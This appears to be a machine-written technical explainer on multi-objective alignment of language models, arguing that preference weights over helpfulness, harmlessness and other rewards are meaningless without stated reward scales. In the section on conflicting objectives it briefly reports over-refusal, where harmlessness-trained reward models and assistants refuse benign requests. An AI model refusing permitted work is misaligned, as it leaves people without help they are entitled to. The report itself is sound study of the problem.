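# Why preference weights in multi-objective alignment are meaningless without a stated normalization

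## Weights, rewards and tradeoffs in multi-objective alignment

Multi-objective alignment is the training or steering of a language model toward several qualities at once. The usual pair is helpfulness and harmlessness, but others include honesty, humor, brevity and faithfulness to a source text. Each quality is an objective with its own numerical score, called a reward. The qualities conflict, so somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Most methods take that decision as a list of weights, one per objective, such as 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, describe such weights as reflecting the "relative importance" of each objective, which is also how an ordinary user would read them. Whether that reading is right depends on facts about the rewards that the weights do not contain.

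### Reward models and policies

The rewards usually come from reward models. A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, set out the standard recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training then pushes the score of the preferred response, $y^+$, above the score of the rejected one, $y^-$, by minimizing

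$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. To get one reward model per objective, developers collect a separate set of comparisons for each, such as one set judging which response is more helpful and another judging which is safer.

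A policy $\pi$ is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the reward model scores only the finished text. The policy's expected reward on objective $i$, written $J_i(\pi)$, is the average score for that objective over many prompts and the policy's responses to them.

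### Why the objectives conflict

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study which comparisons are worth labeling and report raw reward scores for individual responses. One prompt asks for a US senator's home address. A response that gives a purported address scores 9.63 on helpfulness and −30.25 on harmlessness, while a refusal scores −0.46 and 15.13. The first response scores higher on helpfulness and the refusal scores higher on harmlessness, so training on both rewards requires some way to resolve the conflict.

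Disagreements of this kind made up 50–60% of the response pairs that their method selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The method tends to pick pairs on which the objectives disagree, so this figure doesn't show how common disagreements are in the whole dataset. Some of the disagreements are trivial. Two refusals with the same ending differed by 0.25 points on helpfulness and by 2.69 points in the opposite direction on harmlessness, probably only because of their phrasing.

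To study the conflict within reward models, Tanwar and Atanasova trained small ones on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, or both, from the widely used public dataset HH-RLHF. They measured how often each kind of model scored the right response higher on XSTest, a benchmark of dangerous prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Reward model trained on | Prompts the assistant should refuse | Prompts the assistant should answer |
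|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The harmlessness-only model is close to a refusal detector. A better harmlessness reward would not penalize a good answer to an innocent question, so part of the conflict comes from crude scoring and would shrink with better reward models. The conflict over the senator's address would remain. The same tension appears in finished assistants as over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes how stronger safety training can lead a model to refuse benign requests.

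Other pairs of objectives conflict less. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) found little tradeoff between a summary's quality and its faithfulness to the original post, because the two reward models scored responses almost independently.

### The Pareto set and the Pareto front

Another prompt from Vu and colleagues asks how to make a phishing website sophisticated enough to collect personal data. Three versions of one small model, each trained on differently selected comparisons, gave these answers:

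| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuses, and offers guidance on collecting user data legitimately | 11.81 | 12.31 |
| B: refuses, and warns of legal consequences | −5.06 | 18.50 |
| C: refuses, and asks whether the user needs anything else | −10.50 | 11.44 |

Three hypothetical policies, A, B and C, face only this prompt, and each always gives a different one of the answers. We can plot them with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis. A is far to the right, and B is higher but well to the left of A. C is below and to the left of both, so switching from C to either A or B improves both scores, and nobody who cares only about these two rewards has a reason to choose C. Switching between A and B raises one score and lowers the other.

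A and B form the Pareto set, the policies that cannot improve on one objective without loss on another. Their two points on the chart form the Pareto front. A real language model can realize a vast number of policies, so its front usually looks like a curve falling from the upper left to the lower right. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) notes that nobody knows the true front of a real model and that better data or a better training algorithm could push it outward, so researchers can only compare fronts within a given training procedure.

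### The weighted objective

The Pareto set narrows the choice to A and B but does not decide between them. Linear scalarization does, by multiplying each reward by its weight, adding the results, and taking the policy with the highest total. With equal weights, A gets 12.06 and B gets 6.72, so A wins. With 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, A gets 12.21 and B, the bare refusal, gets 13.79, so B wins. The switch happens at a harmlessness weight of about 0.73, and C loses at every weighting.

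Training adds one more term. In the form that Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, give it, with the usual choice of penalty, the quantity to maximize is

$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, J_i(\pi) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

There are $d$ objectives, and the weight vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$ has non-negative entries that by convention sum to 1. As above, $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected reward on objective $i$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is typically the model before this stage of training, after it had learned to imitate good example answers.

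$\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the two policies, over prompts and responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as they separate. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized, and the whole term is called the KL penalty. Developers include it because reward models are imperfect, and a policy optimized against them without restraint tends to produce text that reads badly despite its high scores.

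The resulting policy therefore depends on the weights $w$, the rewards, $\beta$ and the reference policy, and the user supplies only the weights. Kim and colleagues make a related point, that a person who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may ask for (0.75, 0.25) and get behavior they did not intend. They propose a small portfolio of finished policies that people can inspect before choosing, with at least one close to optimal for any weight vector. Users then do not have to choose weights without seeing the results, but "close to optimal" still refers to the weighted sum of whatever rewards the developer supplied.

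### How a weight vector enters a system

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each weight vector. The developer fixes $w$, computes the weighted reward for every response, and trains a policy on it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues measured the compute this takes for helpfulness against harmlessness with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Covering the weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 took eleven runs and 101.94 GPU hours. Three objectives need a far larger grid, and a coarse grid is risky because small changes in preference can shift the best policy considerably. Researchers therefore use separate runs mainly as a baseline for methods that need less compute.

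Merging and mixing reduce the training needed to one run per objective. In the rewarded soups method, Rame and colleagues start from a single pre-trained model, train one expert on each reward alone, and then average the experts' parameters in the proportions the user asks for. They argue that this works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay close enough for the points between them to be good models too. In their summarization tests, the merged models traced fronts close to those from separate runs. However, the proportions in a merge multiply parameters, while the weights in the formula above multiply rewards. Rame and colleagues show that, if the merged models cover the Pareto front, some merge is optimal for every reward weighting, but they do not show that its proportions equal the reward weights. Using the same numbers for both is a practical shortcut, and they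 mention tuning the proportions on held-out examples as the alternative.

Mixing can also happen while the model writes, by running all the experts at every step and combining their predictions for the next token. *MATO* (2026) also changes the weights during the response. It keeps a running score for each objective, shifts weight toward the objective with the lowest score, and uses a penalty to keep the weights near those the user first gave. Comparing scores to find the lowest only makes sense if they share a scale.

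The interface that needs the least compute puts the weight vector in the prompt. MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, places a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question, along with a short description of each objective. During training, the system draws many weight vectors, has the model answer under each, and rewards the answer with the weighted sum for that vector. One model then serves all the weightings, which takes 8.95 GPU hours in the same comparison. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model lists deer, ducks and turkeys at full weight on helpfulness. At equal weights it adds advice to check local laws and get a license, and at full weight on harmlessness it refuses.

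The phrase "80% harmless" in the prompt gets its meaning from training, where it labels whatever behavior earned the highest total of 0.8 times one reward model's score plus 0.2 times another's, so reading it as plain English is a little misleading. If the same system is trained with different reward models, the same phrase can produce different behavior. Other single-model systems give the numbers a different meaning. *One Model for All* (2026) also prepends a preference vector to the prompt, but trains the model so that its vector of rewards comes close to the preference vector, which makes the numbers something like targets.

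### Two operations called normalization

Papers in this field use "normalization" for two different operations, and a reader who confuses them may think a paper addresses a problem that it doesn't.

The weights themselves can be normalized, usually by making them sum to 1. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the weight vector unit length, so that the squares of its entries sum to 1. Its example is (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity, where the negative entry favors shorter answers. Either convention fixes the overall size of the vector without changing the ratios between its entries. For example, (0.8, 0.2) becomes roughly (0.97, 0.24) at unit length, which is still a ratio of four to one. The overall size does not affect which policy is optimal unless there is a KL penalty, in which case doubling every weight has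 the same effect as halving $\beta$.

The other operation puts the rewards on a common scale before they are multiplied by the weights. Wang and colleagues also do this, in a separate step, by rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 100 when they prepare their data. MAESTRO trains its policy on the raw scores, although another part of the system uses a rescaled version. Liu and colleagues use the phrase "normalized reward scores" for a different operation, which converts the scores that several reward models give to one response into positive numbers that sum to 1, for use as weights. That conversion does not itself put the reward models on a common scale, so a model whose scores run high will tend to receive a large weight for that reason alone.

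A weight vector sets how much a point of one reward counts relative to a point of another, but not how much quality a point of either reward represents. Multiplying one reward by a constant can change which policy a fixed weight vector selects, so a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness does not specify a tradeoff until someone states the scale of each reward.

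## What happens to a fixed weight vector when one reward is rescaled

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in three ways, unrelated to the phishing answers above. Response A answers in full regardless of safety, B leaves out the riskiest details, and C refuses. One reward model scores helpfulness from 0 to 10, and another scores harmlessness from 0 to 1. The last three columns show each response's total under equal weights, first with the raw scores, then with helpfulness divided by 10, and then with harmlessness multiplied by 100 instead.

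| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total, raw | Total, helpfulness ÷ 10 | Total, harmlessness × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **5** | 0.5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 0.7 | 3.85 | **0.7** | 38.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **50** |

Equal weights select A in the first case, B in the second and C in the third. The responses, the weights and each reward model's ranking of the responses are the same in all three cases.

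A user who puts 0.8 on harmlessness has the same problem. On the raw scores, A gets 2.00 and B gets 1.96, so weights that seem to strongly favor safety select the least safe response. With helpfulness divided by 10, the same weights select the refusal.

Mixed scales like these occur in practice. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a paper about training a medical model, describes adding rubric checks worth 0 or 1 to a reward model's unbounded scores. If developers add the two directly, the reward with the larger numerical range dominates the total, and a smaller but critical signal can have almost no effect on training. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum the dominant way to combine rewards and lists this sensitivity to scale among its faults.

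We can also ask which harmlessness weights select each response, with the rest of the weight on helpfulness:

| Scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | below 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.96 | above 0.96 |
| Helpfulness ÷ 10 | below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 | above 0.70 |
| Harmlessness × 100 | below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.19 | above 0.19 |

Each of the three responses can be selected on every scale, but at different weights. A front is usually drawn by trying the weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, as *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does for summarization. Nine of those eleven weights select A on the raw scores, but nine select C when harmlessness is multiplied by 100.

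### Why the Pareto set does not change

Replace each reward $r_i$ by $r_i' = c_i r_i + b_i$, where $c_i$ is a positive constant (the reward scale) and $b_i$ is any constant. An average of rescaled scores is the rescaled average, so each policy's expected reward becomes

$$J_i'(\pi) = c_i\, J_i(\pi) + b_i .$$

For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the constant $b_i$ drops out of the difference:

$$J_i'(\pi) - J_i'(\pi') = c_i\,\big[J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi')\big].$$

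Because $c_i$ is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the change does not affect whether $\pi$ beats, ties or loses to $\pi'$ on objective $i$.

One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Dominance depends only on the signs of the differences between the policies' rewards, so every dominance comparison stays the same. The Pareto set, which consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, therefore doesn't change. The Pareto front looks different on a chart because the axes have stretched and shifted, but the same policies lie on it.

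The proof requires each objective's constant $c_i$ to be positive and the same for every prompt. A negative constant would reward what the developer wanted to penalize. If the constant varied between prompts, it would change how much each prompt counts in the average, which could reverse the ranking of two policies that each do better on different prompts.

The result also does not extend to every transformation that preserves each reward model's ranking of single responses. A policy that always gives B has expected rewards of (7, 0.7), so it dominates a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time, which has (5, 0.5). Squaring every score preserves the order of A, B and C on each objective, but B now gets (49, 0.49) and the mixture gets (50, 0.5), so the mixture dominates B. Passing rewards through a curved function therefore changes the alignment problem itself, while multiplying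 them by constants changes only what the weights refer to.

### Effective weights and exchange rates

Putting the rescaled rewards into the weighted sum gives

$$\sum_i w_i J_i'(\pi) \;=\; \sum_i (w_i c_i)\, J_i(\pi) \;+\; \sum_i w_i b_i .$$

The last sum is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy scores highest. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the original rewards, with effective weights $w_i c_i$ in place of $w_i$. A developer who multiplies the harmlessness reward by 100 and keeps equal weights selects the same policy as one who leaves the rewards alone and gives harmlessness 100 times the weight of helpfulness.

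With two objectives and no KL penalty, only the ratio of the effective weights matters. For helpfulness (objective 1) and harmlessness (objective 2), the ratio

$$\frac{w_2\, c_2}{w_1\, c_1}$$

is the exchange rate, the number of raw helpfulness points that the weighted sum gives up for one raw harmlessness point. It explains the example completely. Moving from A to B loses 3 helpfulness points and gains 0.7 harmlessness points, which is worthwhile at any rate above about 4.3. Moving from B to C loses 7 points and gains 0.3, which is worthwhile only above about 23.3. Under equal weights the three scales set the rate at 1, 10 and 100, and so they select A, B and C.

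A small change in scale may not affect which response is selected for a single prompt. For example, exchange rates of 5 and 20 both select B. But a deployed model answers many different prompts, each with its own thresholds, so a moderate change in the exchange rate will probably change the selected response for some of them.

The same algebra shows how to undo a rescaling. If someone multiplies reward $i$ by $c_i$, the weights that select the old policy are

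$$w_i^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \frac{w_i}{c_i},$$

where the symbol $\propto$ means that we then divide all the weights by their total so that they sum to 1. Take the equal weights on the scale where helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, which selected B. Going back to the raw scores multiplies helpfulness by 10, so its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the weight on harmlessness stays at 0.5. Dividing by their sum gives (1/11, 10/11), or about (0.09, 0.91). "Equal weights" on one scale and "91% harmless" on the other are the same preference, an exchange rate of 10 helpfulness points per harmlessness point.

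Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, derive the same rule for a system that writes a response in steps. At each step, a small model proposes seven continuations, and separate scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They prove that normalization doesn't change which tradeoffs some choice of weights can reach, only which weights lead to each tradeoff. In their measurements, harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as honesty scores among the seven candidates. By their calculation, weights of one third each would act, without normalization, like 52.2% harmlessness, 39.0% helpfulness and 8.9% honesty, and they call such weights "uninterpretable".

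With normalization switched off, the average honesty score given by a judge model fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and the average quality score from 0.79 to 0.60, while safety barely changed. The effective weights predict this order, with honesty falling most and safety least. However, the same switch also disabled a step that balanced the weighted scores against a separate ranking of the candidates, so the unequal scales may account for only part of the drop. Even with normalization on, the requested weights had only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with the judged results (0.21), so a common scale clarifies what the weights mean but doesn't ensure that the system can produce the requested balance.

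Only weight vectors that put everything on one objective stay the same under every rescaling. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) prove this in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, where they train a controller for a hybrid truck that has to trade fuel use against battery wear and emissions. Their costs are already on a common scale, and the rescaling comes from normalization, which divides each cost by its current spread $s_i$. This turns the intended weights $w_i$ into weights proportional to $w_i/s_i$. If the spreads all differ, every weight vector that mixes objectives changes, including equal weights. Normalization is therefore one more rescaling, not a way to recover a true set of weights, and it helps only if the user meant the weights to apply to the scale it produces.

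### The KL penalty

So far only the ratios of the effective weights have mattered. With a KL penalty their overall size matters too, because the penalty does not grow when the rewards do. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) gives the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards with this penalty. Adding the reward scales to its formula gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, c_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

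The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted reward. Rescaling one reward therefore changes both the exchange rate between rewards and their strength relative to the penalty.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C one third each, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policies are then as follows.

| Scale | Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | β | A | B | C |
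|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ÷ 10 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.1 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| Raw | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.1 | over 99.9% | about 0.001% | about 0% |
| Raw | (1/11, 10/11) | 0.1 | 2.5% | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Raw | (1/11, 10/11) | 0.18 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |

In the first row, the weighted totals are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. Dividing by $\beta$ gives 5, 7 and 5, so B is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as either of the others. In the second row, the totals are 5, 3.85 and 0.5. Dividing by $\beta$ widens the gap between A and B to 11.5, so A has nearly all the probability.

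The third row applies the conversion rule, which restores B as the favorite, but at 95% instead of 79%, because making the weights sum to 1 has made them larger relative to the penalty. An exact conversion must also rescale $\beta$. The effective weights in the first row are 0.05 and 0.5, which sum to 0.55. Dividing both weights and $\beta$ by 0.55 gives weights of (1/11, 10/11) and a $\beta$ of about 0.18, which reproduces the original policy. Converting published weights to a new reward scale without changing $\beta$ gives the right exchange rate between the rewards but a different model.

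A sweep over the weights with $\beta$ fixed has the same problem. In the formula, the policy depends on the pair $(w_1c_1/\beta, w_2c_2/\beta)$. On the raw scale with $\beta = 0.1$, a sweep from full weight on helpfulness to full weight on harmlessness moves this pair along a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). With helpfulness divided by 10, the line runs from (1, 0) to (0, 10). The two lines meet only at (0, 10), so the sweeps produce different policies everywhere else.

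The raw and rescaled rewards also produce different tradeoff curves, even when we score every policy in raw points. With helpfulness divided by 10, equal weights give expected rewards of about 6.57 for helpfulness and 0.66 for harmlessness. The raw-scale sweep reaches the same helpfulness at a harmlessness weight of about 0.92, with an expected harmlessness of 0.71. At that level of helpfulness, a mixture of B and C reaches the Pareto front at 0.72, whichever scale we use. Both curves lie inside the front because the penalty keeps some probability on every response. A reader comparing the curves might credit the raw-scale system with a better training method, when the only difference is that its rewards are larger relative to the same penalty.

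As $\beta$ shrinks or the rewards grow, the policy settles on the single response with the highest weighted reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that such a policy falls short by a definite amount when judged under other weights that favor a different response. An unnoticed change of scale causes this shortfall. For example, the model in the second row of the table gives A almost every time. A is worth 0.5 to a user who wanted equal weights on the divided scale, when 0.7 was available.

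Reward scale also affects the weights when already-trained models are combined. Shi and colleagues' method mixes single-reward experts by raising each one's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. If expert $i$ was trained on $c_i r_i$ with penalty $\beta_i$, the formula above implies that its effective weight in the mixture of whole responses is proportional to $w_i c_i/\beta_i$. Shi and colleagues assume a common $\beta$, which removes one source of distortion, but the reward scales remain. Their paper presents the weights as giving users precise and interpretable control. The control may well be precise, but users can interpret it only if they know how strongly each expert was trained, which the mixing step does not reveal.

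### Adding a constant

Adding a constant to a reward does not change how a weighted sum ranks policies. If every harmlessness score goes up by 5, every policy's total goes up by the same amount. In the formula with the KL penalty, the constant multiplies every response's factor by the same number, which cancels when we make the probabilities sum to 1. The constant can vary between prompts, as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt. For example, a reward model that scores every response to a medical question too high by the same amount does not change the effect of the weights.

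This depends on the weighted sum. Some methods instead maximize the lowest of the expected rewards, a rule called max-min, to avoid sacrificing any one objective. With helpfulness divided by 10, responses A, B and C score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their lower scores are 0, 0.7 and 0, so max-min selects B. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score changes the lower scores to 1, 0.7 and 0, so max-min selects A. Subtracting 1 from the original harmlessness scores changes them to -1, -0.3 and 0, so max-min selects C. A weighted sum with equal weights selects B in all three cases.

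*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem. If one reward is below the others for every response, max-min follows that reward and largely ignores the rest. The paper's remedy is to subtract from each reward a quantity that depends on the prompt and the reference policy but not on the response. It calls this normalization and describes it as putting the rewards on a shared scale. However, the subtraction only shifts each reward by a constant for each prompt, so a reward that was 100 times too large remains so. The shift can change what max-min selects, but it cannot change the policy for fixed weights.

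### What "meaningless" covers

Engineers have used weighted sums for decades to design structures and machines, and have run into similar trouble. Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, report that misunderstandings of what the weights mean make choosing them inefficient. Even weights that seem satisfactory beforehand may lead to an unacceptable design, and the engineer then has to pick new ones and solve the problem again.

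Marler and Arora returned to the subject six years later in *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization* (2010). They examine what determines the solution that a given set of weights selects, and they identify fundamental deficiencies in using weights to state preferences in advance. Beed, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Approach for Improving Weights for Solving Multi-Objective Route Optimization Problem*, summarize Marler and Arora's conclusion that a weighted sum is only a linear approximation of a person's preferences, so even well-chosen weights can produce a result that does not match them.

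Stating the scale makes a weight vector definite, but the vector may still misrepresent what someone wants. An exchange rate of 10 helpfulness points per harmlessness point applies equally to a dangerous response and to one that is already very safe. A person might give up 10 helpfulness points to remove a real danger but refuse to give up even one to make a safe answer slightly safer. Constant weights can't express that preference on any linear scale. The 2004 survey cites the engineer Achille Messac's point that the weights would have to vary with the objectives to match such a preference accurately.

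Part of the confusion comes from using one number as both a priority and a weight. Mausser distinguishes the two for investment portfolios in *Normalization in Multi-Objective Optimization*. A priority is how important an objective is to the investor, and a weight is the number that multiplies the objective in the formula. If the variance of a portfolio's return is around 0.01 and its trading cost is around 10,000, an investor who considers them equally important needs a weight on variance a million times the weight on cost. Users of language models typically think they are giving priorities, but the system uses the numbers as weights on the rewards.

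The claim that a weight vector is meaningless without a scale can now be put exactly. Take any positive weights $w$, such as 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, and any other positive weights $v$. If the reward scales happen to be $c_i = v_i/w_i$, the effective weights are $v$. So long as nobody states the scales, "0.8 harmless" is compatible with every policy that some positive weighting would select, from the one that almost ignores harmlessness to the one that almost ignores everything else. It rules out none of them. (Some efficient policies are beyond the reach of any weighted sum, but they are so on every scale.)

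A weight of 0.8 is meaningless by itself. Together with the reward models and any constants applied to them, it determines an exchange rate between the rewards. If $\beta$ and the reference policy are also specified, it determines the optimal policy.

A weight still has some meaning when the reward scales are known only approximately. Suppose the ratio between a system's two reward scales is within a factor of two of the ratio the user has in mind. A request for four to one in favor of harmlessness then acts as something between two to one and eight to one, which still favors harmlessness. Within one system, the direction of a change is also reliable. With two objectives and no KL penalty, raising the harmlessness weight never lowers the expected harmlessness of the optimal policy. A user can therefore adjust the weight until the responses look right, but the resulting setting is no guide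 to the right weight on another system.

Even an exact exchange rate between rewards is only in raw points, and how much quality a point represents depends on how the reward model's scale was set.

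## Where the scale of a reward model comes from

The scale of a reward model trained on comparisons depends on how consistently people preferred one response to another, not on how much the objective matters to anyone.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The training recipe for reward models rests on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form that Wang and colleagues use for MPO, the chance that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

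$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Solving for the difference in scores gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is the log-odds of the preference. If 90% of raters prefer the first response, the gap is $\log 9$, or 2.20 points. If 70% do, it is 0.85, and if they split evenly it is zero. The size of a point is a convention of the formula. Chess ratings use nearly the same formula with a smaller unit, so that a player with an expected score of 90% is about 382 Elo points ahead.

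Real datasets seldom contain many votes on the same pair. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) note in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that each prompt has only one pair of responses in the data they consider. A figure such as 90% therefore describes a group of similar pairs that the reward model cannot tell apart, and it gives all of them roughly the same reward gap.

Comparisons determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted preference, so the data leave one constant free for each prompt. These constants have no effect on a weighted sum, as the previous section showed, but they do affect the statistics people use to describe a reward's scale. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 1 and 2, and two responses to another score 11 and 12. The standard deviation within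 each prompt is 0.5, but over all four scores it is about 5, and nearly all of that comes from a constant that the training data did not determine.

Some recent work takes this into account. *DARC* (2026), which combines several reward models to choose among candidate responses, computes the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores separately for every prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) tests reward models on selection across prompts, where the constants do matter, and compares raw scores with scores centered on each prompt's average.

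### Label noise as a hidden weight

Suppose the better response in a typical pair is better by the same amount, $d$, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Each rater perceives this difference with some random error, and the errors follow a logistic distribution with spread $s$. The chance that a rater picks the better response is then $\sigma(d/s)$, so training recovers $d/s$ instead of $d$. The reward scale is

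$$c = \frac{1}{s},$$

and doubling the noise in the labels halves the reward.

If raters agree 90% of the time about helpfulness and 70% of the time about harmlessness, the same difference in quality produces a gap of 2.20 points in the helpfulness reward and 0.85 in the harmlessness reward. At the same stated weight, helpfulness therefore has about 2.6 times the effective weight of harmlessness. Equal weights act like 72% helpfulness and 28% harmlessness, and a user who asks for 80% harmlessness gets about 61%. Nobody chose this imbalance, and more careful raters or clearer instructions would reduce it.

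How developers handle ties can shrink a reward model's scale just as much. In the medical data behind *Quark Medical Alignment*, experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs. Developers usually discard such pairs. Suppose a developer instead makes the experts choose, and they pick at random on the tied half while agreeing 90% of the time on the rest. Overall agreement falls to 70%. A reward model that cannot distinguish the ties from the other pairs will give every pair a reward gap of 0.85, compared with 2.20 for a model trained without the ties.

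Some rater errors shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. If raters click the wrong button on 10% of pairs, regardless of the responses, 99% agreement falls to 89.2% and 70% agreement falls to 66%. The corresponding reward gaps fall by more than half, from 4.60 to 2.11, and by about a fifth, from 0.85 to 0.66. A weight multiplies every gap by the same factor, so changing the weights cannot fully undo these errors.

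### Why near-unanimous labels inflate the scale

When a share $p$ of raters prefers the first response and the current gap is $\Delta$, the slope of the training loss with respect to the gap is

$$\sigma(\Delta) - p.$$

Training widens the gap $\Delta$ while $\sigma(\Delta)$ is below $p$ and stops when the two are equal. If $p$ is 0.9, it stops at a gap of 2.20. If $p$ is 1, it never stops, because $\sigma(\Delta)$ is below 1 for every finite gap. The size of the gradient in that case, $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, falls from 0.1 at a gap of 2.20 to 0.01 at 4.60, but it never reaches zero. In the simplest case, where training adjusts the gap directly with a small, constant learning rate, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times longer adds about 2.3 points.

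Something outside the preference data has to stop this growth, such as ending training early or adding regularization, a penalty on large parameters. The penalty affects the scale directly because the score is usually a linear function of the network's last internal state, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, so shrinking the final layer's parameters shrinks every score.

The problem also arises for objectives on which people disagree. If each pair has only one label, a large network that can memorize its training data fits every pair as if the raters were unanimous. The scale of its rewards then depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the strength of the penalty, as well as on the raters. Two developers could train on identical comparisons and get rewards of quite different sizes.

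Ordinary tests of reward models do not reveal this, because they measure accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also tests prompts that have several correct answers, checking whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct ones. This tests the relative sizes of gaps within one model, but multiplying all of the model's scores by 100 would not change the result.

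### Ratings, rule checks and classifiers

Some reward models learn from ratings instead of comparisons. A model trained by regression predicts the average rating, so its rewards use the scale of the rating form, and a form that runs from 0 to 10 gives a wider range of rewards than one that runs from 1 to 5. Random rater errors don't change the average rating as long as they cancel out, but in the Bradley-Terry model the same errors shrink the gap between the rewards of two responses.

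Regression can also compress scores, because a model that cannot tell good responses from bad ones predicts something near the average for both. *RewardVerse* (2026) compared the scores of six video reward models with human ratings after mapping them all to a range of 1 to 5. Most of the models either crowded their scores into a narrow band or shifted them toward one end. A constant shift is harmless in a weighted sum, but a narrow band lowers the reward's effective weight.

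Rule checks, such as whether an answer cites a source, usually give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so their scale depends on the number the developer chose for a pass. *Quark Medical Alignment* combines checks of this kind with Bradley-Terry scores. If the two were added at equal weights without normalization, passing one check would raise the total as much as a 1-point increase in the Bradley-Terry score, which is the gap between two responses when 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring one. That might be far too little for a check on drug interactions and too much for one on table formatting.

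A reward's scale can also come from a classifier. In MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues use a humor classifier's logit for the humorous class as the reward, meaning its raw output before conversion to a probability. This measures how strongly the classifier's output points to "humorous", which is not quite the same as how funny the text is. If the classifier has a separate logit for each class, adding the same amount to both leaves the predicted probability unchanged. Training therefore does not fix the level of either logit, and that level can differ from response to response. Taking the difference between the two logits would remove the ambiguity.

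### Implicit rewards and mixed policies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy $\pi_\theta$ still implies a reward, which Im and colleagues write as

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the free constant of the Bradley-Terry model. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. The first term is $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio, which measures how much more likely the response has become than under the reference policy.

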